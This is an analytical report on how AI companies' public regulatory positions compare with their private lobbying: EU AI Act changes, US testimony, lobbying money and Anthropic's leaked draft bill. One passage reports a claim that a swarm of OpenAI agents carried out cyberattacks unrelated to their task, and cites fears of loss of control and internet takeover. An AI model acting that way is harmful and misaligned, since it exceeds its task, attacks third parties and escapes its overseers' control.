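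The AI Office also gained powers. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. It can inspect the company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines. It can also charge the company daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover to force it to cooperate. OpenAI and Google probably didn't request these changes, although a single European supervisor may suit them better than 27 national ones.

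Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making such material. Companies whose generative AI was on sale before August had until the same day to start marking its output, including text.

The high-risk duties that OpenAI asked officials to narrow in September 2022 do not yet apply. Until December 2027, a company can sell CV-screening software in the EU without carrying out the AI Act's conformity assessment, though it must still follow other laws, such as those against discrimination.

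## Have the firms' later requests in the United States matched their 2023 testimony?

OpenAI's requests no longer match Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable models. In 2025 he rejected government approval before release, and in 2026 OpenAI asked for compulsory federal tests that could not stop a release. Google has moved the other way, from relying on existing regulators to proposing a new, industry-funded one. Microsoft's main statement on the subject is still its 2023 licensing plan. The companies made most of these changes in public, so they are changes of position rather than a gap between public and private statements. There is only thin evidence that the companies' private message in Washington is different.

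### What congressional staff said in 2024

Most of that evidence comes from *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, a Time magazine article by Henshall (2024). He reported that companies which had publicly welcomed regulation were often less supportive of particular rules in closed-door meetings with congressional offices. Sources who had attended such meetings or knew about them said companies tended to favour very permissive or voluntary rules. One congressional staffer told him that technology companies push back whenever anyone tries to make them do something.

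If this describes OpenAI and Microsoft, it contradicts their testimony, because a licence is not voluntary. But readers have disagreed about which companies Henshall meant. A later article quoted the passage as a description of OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out the lines about Microsoft and other established companies. A critic objected that the cut changed the meaning. In the original, Henshall mentions Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, before describing Smith's licensing proposal and the White House commitments that both the newer firms and the "tech giants" had signed. He then writes that "the same companies" are less supportive in private.

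He probably meant the whole group, including Microsoft. But what a group tends to do may not be true of every member, and Henshall doesn't attribute a specific request to any company. No one can check the accounts against official notes, as Perrigo could in Brussels. A company might also support licences for frontier models but oppose a mandatory rule for ordinary chatbots, and a staffer could fairly describe that as pushing back. The article is decent evidence that the industry favoured weaker regulation in private than in public, but weak evidence against any one firm.

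### The open change in 2025

In his first week back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump repealed the Biden administration's AI policies and ordered new ones to speed up AI's growth. Companies sent the White House suggestions for what became its AI Action Plan. Calcalist's *AI giants reverse course, push Trump to roll back regulations*, which drew on a New York Times report, said that OpenAI, Google and Meta urged the administration to block state AI rules, support training models on copyrighted work, and give them access to federal data. OpenAI made its case in a 15-page submission. Google and OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, and in 2025 OpenAI resisted its milder successor, SB 53, which it now supports.

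Asking for preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject, doesn't by itself conflict with the 2023 testimony. Altman and Smith had both wanted a federal agency, and a company that answers to one national regulator can reasonably argue against answering to fifty state regulators as well. But Congress had passed no law on frontier models by 2025, so blocking state laws then would have removed the only binding rules available.

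Altman went further on 8 May 2025, when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Cruz, its chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU and adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

It's fair to call Altman's answer a reversal. In 2023 his first request to Kennedy was for a licensing agency, and a licence is a form of prior approval. The question was loaded, and the comparison with the EU was misleading, because the AI Act lets a company release a general-purpose model without asking permission. Altman could also oppose heavy-handed approval for AI in general and still want licences for a few very powerful models. But if he did still want them, he could have distinguished heavy approval from light, and he didn't. He gave the answer at a public hearing, where any senator could compare it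 with his earlier testimony.

### OpenAI's 2026 proposals

In June 2026, OpenAI went back to asking for compulsory rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, report serious safety incidents, secure unreleased models against theft, and protect whistleblowers.

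These duties resemble two of Altman's three requests to Kennedy, safety tests and independent audits, but don't include the third, a licence. CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for an evaluation, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

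If CAISI found that a new model gives dangerous help to someone trying to make a pathogen, the agency that Altman described in 2023 could have refused a licence. Under the 2026 plan, OpenAI could publish the finding, explain why it considers its safeguards good enough, and release the model.

Under OpenAI's plan, the government would have more power to punish developers than to block their models. OpenAI accepts "enforceable consequences" for companies that neglect their duties on transparency, reporting and safety, but doesn't suggest what the consequences should be. It also says the law should hold developers responsible for severe harms and not give them blanket protection from liability. Federal agencies would have to stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. That would give developers a commercial reason to submit their models, but the plan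 doesn't say that a model would have to do well in the evaluation.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory". She notes that the deadline would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving the office a limited extension instead of allowing the release automatically. A published warning doesn't prevent a release, and suing a company after a catastrophe can't reverse the damage. But she also sees legitimate value in not having a single government censor between a company and its customers, and considers most of the plan workable for all but the most catastrophic risks.

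Khan also worries about the order in which Congress might act. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda, a day after publishing the plan, that it supports overriding state laws on frontier risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". That condition makes the request more defensible than the one in 2025. But a law can override state rules as soon as it takes effect, whereas CAISI would need years to develop tests for some of the risks on OpenAI's list, such as loss of control over a model. If Congress overrode state laws and set up federal testing in the same bill, the state laws could stop applying long before the federal tests worked.

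*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' proposals and says OpenAI hadn't addressed whether CAISI should be able to halt releases. The paper relies on the policy agenda and a later essay, which don't discuss the question, but OpenAI's June plan rules out giving CAISI that power.

OpenAI's tone has since become more urgent. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that governments should set shared standards for when development should "slow or stop", even if that slowed progress. He also promised that the company would stop work on systems it couldn't make safe enough. Yet he still recommended the June plan as the path to a federal law, and under that plan the company would still decide whether to stop a release.

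OpenAI now prefers an evaluator without the power to refuse a model. This weakens the best defence of its lobbying in Brussels, which is that the company wanted light rules for GPT-3 and licences for much more powerful models. By September 2026, according to Lehane, OpenAI's agents could do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and he called for stricter safeguards as models grew more powerful. If licensing was right for the models that Altman expected in 2023, the case for it should have become stronger. OpenAI has not explained this change publicly. It may have concluded that a licensing agency would be slow or easy to abuse, which are respectable reasons, but Altman knew about the risk of delay when he first proposed one.

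### Google and Microsoft

Google now asks for more regulation than it did in 2023, when it asked for less than OpenAI did. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google argues that such a body could pay market salaries and keep up with the technology better than an ordinary agency.

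Before releasing a significantly new frontier model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and tested the model properly. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed that framework. Once the FARO had set technical standards, it could require audits against those too.

The early audits would be lenient. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, the company could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, and the final version would go to the FARO in confidence. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as "voluntary", although the white paper also discusses enforcing standards and compares the FARO to private bodies with binding rules.

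Google doesn't say whether the FARO could block a release or what penalties it could impose. Its examples differ too much to make this clear. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the business, while doctors can choose not to join the American Medical Association. A FARO modelled on the first could be quite powerful. Under the plan as written, the developer certifies itself, and Pielemeier and colleagues also read the plan as certification without a government power to refuse.

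In 2023, Google opposed a new regulator and told EU negotiators that computing power was a poor threshold for regulation. It no longer opposes a new regulator. It still considers computing power a poor threshold, but now accepts using 10²⁶ operations to decide which companies must join the FARO until someone develops a test of capabilities. That figure is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

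For everyday AI, Google mostly wants to apply and amend existing law, as it did in 2023, but it also asks Congress for some binding rules, including watermarks on AI-generated content and protections for children who use chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that by separating frontier risks from familiar ones, the company influences which harms lawmakers treat as AI problems. That is true, but any proposal has to make such distinctions, and the EU's AI Act makes them too.

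Microsoft's current position is harder to determine because Pielemeier and colleagues rely mainly on its 2023 blueprint, while their sources for the other companies are recent. Based on the blueprint, Microsoft still wants the government to license the most capable models and the data centres that train them, which would let the government block more than OpenAI's or Google's plan would. Pielemeier and colleagues also quote Smith's criticism of the current patchwork as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". But leaving an old proposal on a website takes no effort, so the blueprint doesn't show that Microsoft's lobbyists ask for licences when they meet members of Congress in 2026.

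| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What government could block under the 2023 proposal | Release of a powerful model without a licence | Release of a frontier model without a licence | Whatever existing agencies could already block |
| What it could block under the current proposal | No releases, but agencies could not use unevaluated frontier systems | The same as in 2023 | No stated power to block releases |
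| What it could punish under the current proposal | Neglect of testing, reporting and safety duties, with liability for severe harms | No separate penalties in the 2023 plan | Unspecified breaches of the FARO's rules |
| State laws | Override those on frontier risks once a federal framework exists | Criticism of the patchwork | Federal lead on national security, with no explicit call to override |

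### The Massachusetts bill

A Massachusetts bill has tested how far the companies will accept outside evaluation. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that leading developers would need an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. Evaluators would look for dangers that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

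The bill also requires an annual audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules, similar to one in Illinois. It is stricter because of its more frequent reviews, in which evaluators would judge the model itself, regardless of the developer's rules.

OpenAI objects to those reviews. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The company told Ryan that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and that states should follow Illinois instead. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI. Anthropic supports the bill and calls it the strongest AI legislation in the country.

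A thorough review every four months could take significant time from engineers who might otherwise be working on the next model. But the state would have no veto, so an unfavourable review could not keep a finished model off the market. In that respect the bill requires less than Altman asked for in 2023, when he wanted both licences and independent audits.

OpenAI's better argument is that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. Lehane (2026) made this argument in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. An evaluator without that access might miss a risk or mishandle sensitive findings about weapons. The argument applies better to reviews by state officials than to the Massachusetts plan, which would have outside organisations do the reviews. OpenAI's own federal plan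 also relies on outside organisations for periodic technical assessments, though CAISI would certify them.

In September, Lehane listed "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation among the state measures that OpenAI had supported. This is accurate if he meant the annual audit, which OpenAI had already accepted in Illinois, but a reader who had missed Fowler's comments could easily think that OpenAI supported the whole bill. In the same post, Lehane wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts, which is hard to reconcile with opposing the state bill that would raise it furthest. However, he endorsed a California bill to approve independent organisations that assess AI risks, so OpenAI's resistance to state involvement had softened somewhat.

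The bill may fail for reasons unrelated to the companies. The House passed its own version by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers began working on a common text on 30 July and still had not agreed in early December. The bill dies unless the chambers agree on a text and pass it by 5 January 2027.

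### The firms' reasons

The companies most often argue that different state laws would slow them down. Lehane proposes an alternative he calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass very similar laws, as he says California, New York and Illinois have done, and Congress then turns the common elements into a national standard. He warns that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and take up resources that developers could spend on safety, especially at start-ups and small companies.

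The concern about start-ups is weak when applied to frontier safety laws. Lehane wrote in September that such rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and the Massachusetts reviews are for leading developers. A large company would find several sets of reviews annoying and expensive but could afford them. The stronger version of his argument is that contradictory tests could waste the time of the few people who know how to run them.

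Competition with China is the other main reason. Calcalist reports that OpenAI's 2025 submission cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained an advanced model with far less computing power than its American rivals. OpenAI warned that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones could not rely on fair use, the copyright exception that AI companies invoke for training. This copyright argument does little to justify blocking state safety laws. Altman had already raised the worry about China in 2023 while still wanting a licensing agency, though DeepSeek's success may have made him take the danger more seriously.

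OpenAI gives the opposite reason for its more recent move towards regulation. Lehane says a recent jump in what AI can do led the company to reconsider some California bills it had not previously endorsed. This fits Altman's original view that rules should become stricter as models become more capable.

Federal policy has also given companies a reason to want formal rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and Axios reported that OpenAI faced government delays to its latest release. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives at frontier companies considered this improvised control more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed and now wanted a formal framework. A law with a fixed deadline and an evaluator who cannot block releases would limit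 the government as well as the industry. That may help explain the industry's renewed interest in regulation, but not necessarily OpenAI's plan, which came out more than three weeks before the Politico report.

### Lobbying money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly. It spent $260,000 in 2023, the year of Altman's first testimony, and $800,000 in the first half of 2024, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Axios reported that it spent a record $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, calculated that this was nearly double the amount a year earlier.

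Google and Microsoft still spend much more. Google reported spending $3.57 million in the same quarter, and Microsoft $2.69 million. Their totals for the first half of the year were about $6.5 million and $5 million, roughly in line with previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. In all of 2025, Google's parent company Alphabet spent $13.1 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

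The increase continued in the third quarter of 2026. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. That total excludes Google and Microsoft. The group's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Stan's add up to $4.4 million, so the two sets are not comparable.

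None of these sums shows how much a company spent on AI regulation. Henshall noted that the share of lobbying money spent on AI is unknown, which matters most for Google and Microsoft because they have many other businesses. He also reported that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, so some of the growth reflects wider interest in AI.

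The sums don't show what the companies wanted either, because a quarterly total combines lobbying against regulation with lobbying for government support, and a company can do the second without the first. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* that the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. The Project On Government Oversight's total includes Anthropic, which supports the Massachusetts bill, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, can't be right in telling the group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

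Lobbying reports also leave out election spending, which is now far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anthropic, so this total also combines money from companies that disagree about how strict the rules should be.

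## How did Anthropic's leaked draft bill differ from its public proposals?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had privately given to congressional offices. The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public proposals in two clear ways. It set no standards for the outside evaluators who would check AI models, and it would have overridden state laws without the strong federal rules that Anthropic had said should come first. Critics also attacked its limits on the government's power to block dangerous models, although Anthropic had already publicly suggested some of them.

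Much of the evidence on OpenAI, Microsoft and Google consists of quoted fragments or papers written long before the public statements. Anthropic's draft and public proposals, however, date from the same year and address the same lawmakers, so readers can compare them almost clause by clause. Anthropic also confirmed that the draft was its own. The company has a reputation for wanting strict rules, and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described it as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab". But the leak alone can't show that Anthropic is less consistent than its rivals, whose private drafts might differ from their public positions more or less than Anthropic's did.

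### The public proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

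Each developer would also regularly engage a qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. Anthropic warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also recommended standards for evaluators and said the government should explore licensing them.

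Anthropic was less definite about blocking models. It thought there should be some way to "block or deter" the release of models that posed significant catastrophic risks, but gave lawmakers a range of options. Under the main option, an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could act if the developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, with temporary orders for imminent risks.

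Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was firmer in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards. He suggested that either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could evaluate the models.

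The framework also proposed that Congress preempt state law only if it passed a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law would override state law only on the specific functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

Three months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

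Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt training. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, similar to the access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

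### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

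Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The draft was stricter on this point than Anthropic's framework, which had set no such deadline for evaluators.

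Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft "much weaker". FRONTIER itself was not especially strict. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a June version would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws on AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought that version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

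| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | An agency could act directly or through a court, on several grounds | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request, for imminent dangers only | Easier than under the draft, according to critics |
| Evaluators | Qualified, with government standards and possibly licences | Register and certify themselves | Must meet standards or licensing requirements |
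| State laws on frontier AI | Override narrowly, and only after a rigorous federal law | Override, and stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks | Override, but without the clause on suspending models |
| Security and automated AI research | Security programme required, automated research among the four risks | Better than FRONTIER, according to Hashim | Weaker than the draft, according to Hashim |

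Hashim praised the draft's provisions on companies' security, and said it had ways of handling automated AI research and failures to contain a model. But he considered these one step forward against "two massive steps back", on evaluators and on blocking. He also thought the timing made the weaknesses worse. FRONTIER's sponsors had written their bill before a summer of incidents with AI agents made Congress more receptive to strict rules, and Anthropic circulated its draft afterwards.

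### Evaluators without standards

The draft differs most clearly from the framework in how it treats evaluators. In June, Anthropic wanted standards for evaluators and raised the possibility of licensing them. According to Hashim, the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic had given essentially the same warning about evaluator shopping in June. The proposals it made then would have reduced the danger, because an evaluator gains nothing from a reputation for leniency if an agency assigns evaluators at random.

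Letting developers pay for their evaluations is less of a departure from the framework, which already expected each developer to engage its own evaluator, although it also suggested a common industry fund to keep evaluators financially independent. It is more worrying for developers to pay when nobody checks whether the evaluator is competent. A developer could follow the draft's payment rule, choose an evaluator with a record of finding no problems, and hire the same one again the next year.

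### Blocking a dangerous model

Two of the features that critics disliked were already in the public framework. It had listed court enforcement as an option and recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the source of the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the figures on that ground in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the figures did not limit companies' liability or the government's other tools, but that it was "probably time" to look at them again.

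Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought they had been too high all along, but that the summer's incidents had made it politically possible to ask for lower ones.

The draft was narrower than the framework in other respects. Under the framework's main option, an agency could stop further releases if a developer had not published a risk report or had given its evaluator too little access. The draft allowed a block only for an imminent danger. The framework had mentioned imminence only as a reason for fast, temporary orders. If a model gave a group dangerous help with a pathogen that would take a year to produce, the risk would be significant, but a judge might well decide that it was not imminent.

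The draft also gave evaluators' findings less weight than the framework did. The framework would have let an agency act on an evaluator's finding of significant risk. According to Hashim, the draft required the Commerce Department to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Cimino said Anthropic wanted the department to ask a court for a block, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". That sounds closer to the framework than to the draft Hashim describes.

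Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available. This imbalance may matter less because the court could block a model only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Still, a developer's lawyers would use the clause, and it is hard to see why Anthropic didn't require the court to weigh both harms.

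Critics and the company disagree about whether the procedure would be fast enough. Cimino compared it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and argued that the power to halt a model was great enough to need safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He noted that even workplace safety law comes close to this, because officials can get a temporary court order without giving notice. He also pointed out that the Commerce Department would probably get its inside information from an evaluator chosen by the developer. But he took the risk of abuse seriously.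 The government had already taken down Anthropic's Fable 5 model in what he called a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he wanted a formal procedure that developers could quickly challenge in court.

Hashim thought the draft would arguably have made models harder to stop than they are under existing law, and Calvin thought it likely, because the draft would have prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Cimino replied that the draft left the federal government's national security powers and export controls in place. Both sides could be right, since the draft could have removed these state powers without reducing federal ones.

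Even with these limits, the draft would have given the government more power to stop a release than OpenAI's public plan of June 2026, which only let federal evaluators recommend changes.

### State laws

The draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim says the overridden laws would have included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic helped to pass all three. The draft would probably also have overridden the independent reviews in the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic publicly supports.

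Anthropic had never ruled out preemption, so asking for some did not contradict its public position. But the draft did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June. It had no standards for evaluators and narrower grounds for blocking models, so it did not match the strongest measures in the framework.

Hashim objected to the draft's rigidity, which made the loss of state laws more serious. The Commerce Department could not set standards for what counts as a safe model, so once the state laws had gone, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The framework, by contrast, called for an agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules covered, and possibly to update other rules. Hashim noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has good reason to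 want rules that officials can update quickly.

Cimino's reply on preemption was his most detailed. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He added that preemption was normal in fields such as nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He pointed out that the draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers and child protection, preserved state common law on liability, and favoured the states where the wording was ambiguous. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation.

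Cimino nevertheless conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", and said Anthropic would revise it to match the framework better and to make clear that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. The concession establishes that the draft went further than the framework on preemption, but not whether Anthropic had meant it to. Imprecise drafting could explain an overly broad clause, but it explains the missing federal standards poorly. Mowshowitz considered the promised revision an improvement but still unacceptable, because the rest of the draft was not the very strong standard that Anthropic had said it wanted.

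### Anthropic's account of the draft

Anthropic at first presented the draft as a faithful version of its public position. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, quotes a spokesperson saying that the draft "represents the proposals" in the framework. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes a longer version of the statement, in which the spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

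Cimino was more cautious a few days later. He said federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework could look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared a translation of its ideas with a few congressional offices. The draft did not include everything the company ultimately wants in law. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

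That is a reasonable explanation for leaving out limits on the pace of AI progress, which raise hard legal questions and which Amodei had proposed only weeks before the leak. It is less convincing for embedded evaluators, since Anthropic had already committed to them and wanted governments to require them of others. It can't explain the missing standards for evaluators, which Anthropic had recommended in June. Mowshowitz accepted that a company need not put its ideal law into a draft, but he argued that a draft still shows what the company is asking for and can become the starting point for negotiations. He therefore took this one as a sign that Anthropic would accept a weak law.

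Amodei's next proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), were much more ambitious. He set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei described the principles as an early outline and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, dates the essay to 30 November and reports that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

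In December, Amodei himself responded to criticism of the leaked draft. He said he had not read the draft, agreed that it was too broad on preemption, and argued that passing strong bills requires compromise in private.

If Amodei had not read the draft, its differences from his essays are poor evidence that he personally said one thing and asked for another. They are still good evidence about Anthropic, because its federal affairs team gave the draft to lawmakers and its spokesperson endorsed it. His argument about compromise may explain the preemption clause, given the reluctance in Congress that Cimino described. It explains less well why the draft did not require evaluators to meet standards or obtain licences. FRONTIER included such a requirement and already had a Republican sponsor, so Anthropic did not obviously need to give it up to win support from both parties.

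## What have systematic studies of AI company influence found?

Researchers have identified many ways AI companies influence policy, but none of the main studies measures the gap between a firm's public statements and its private requests. The studies draw on experts' opinions, news reports, public comments and published arguments, which are easier to get than private documents. They explain fairly well how influence works but are poor evidence of how common it is.

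### What policy experts worry about

In early work on this question, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were one current and one former congressional staffer, and people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with European organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

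They showed the experts a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that shape research | 10 |
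| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Companies do much of their agenda-setting in public. Interviewees said companies argue that regulation would let China win an AI race, and promote their own safety policies as a model for law. In three interviews, experts said companies had pushed for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google asked for the same approach in Brussels.

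Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the danger critics of licensing usually raise. Most experts also thought the industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Capture requires a harmful policy as well as influence, and in early 2024 the United States had little AI policy to examine.

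The table shows how many experts considered each channel important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. Someone from OpenAI might have disagreed with much of what the others said. The researchers looked only for harmful influence, so the interviews can't show how often a company's advice improved a rule.

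According to the study's one sentence on the gap, many companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. The sources for that sentence are Perrigo's reporting and, apparently, Henshall's (the citation spells the name "Henshaw"). Citing the study as further evidence of the gap therefore counts the two Time articles twice.

### Counting cases in the news

Later researchers have tried to count cases of influence instead of gathering opinions. In June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted reported cases into 27 mechanisms in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. The team, from Trinity College Dublin, the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, based the list on earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. The list includes lobbying and hiring former officials, as well as "elusion of law", which means breaking existing laws or interpreting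 them in dubious ways. Wei and colleagues did not list this last mechanism.

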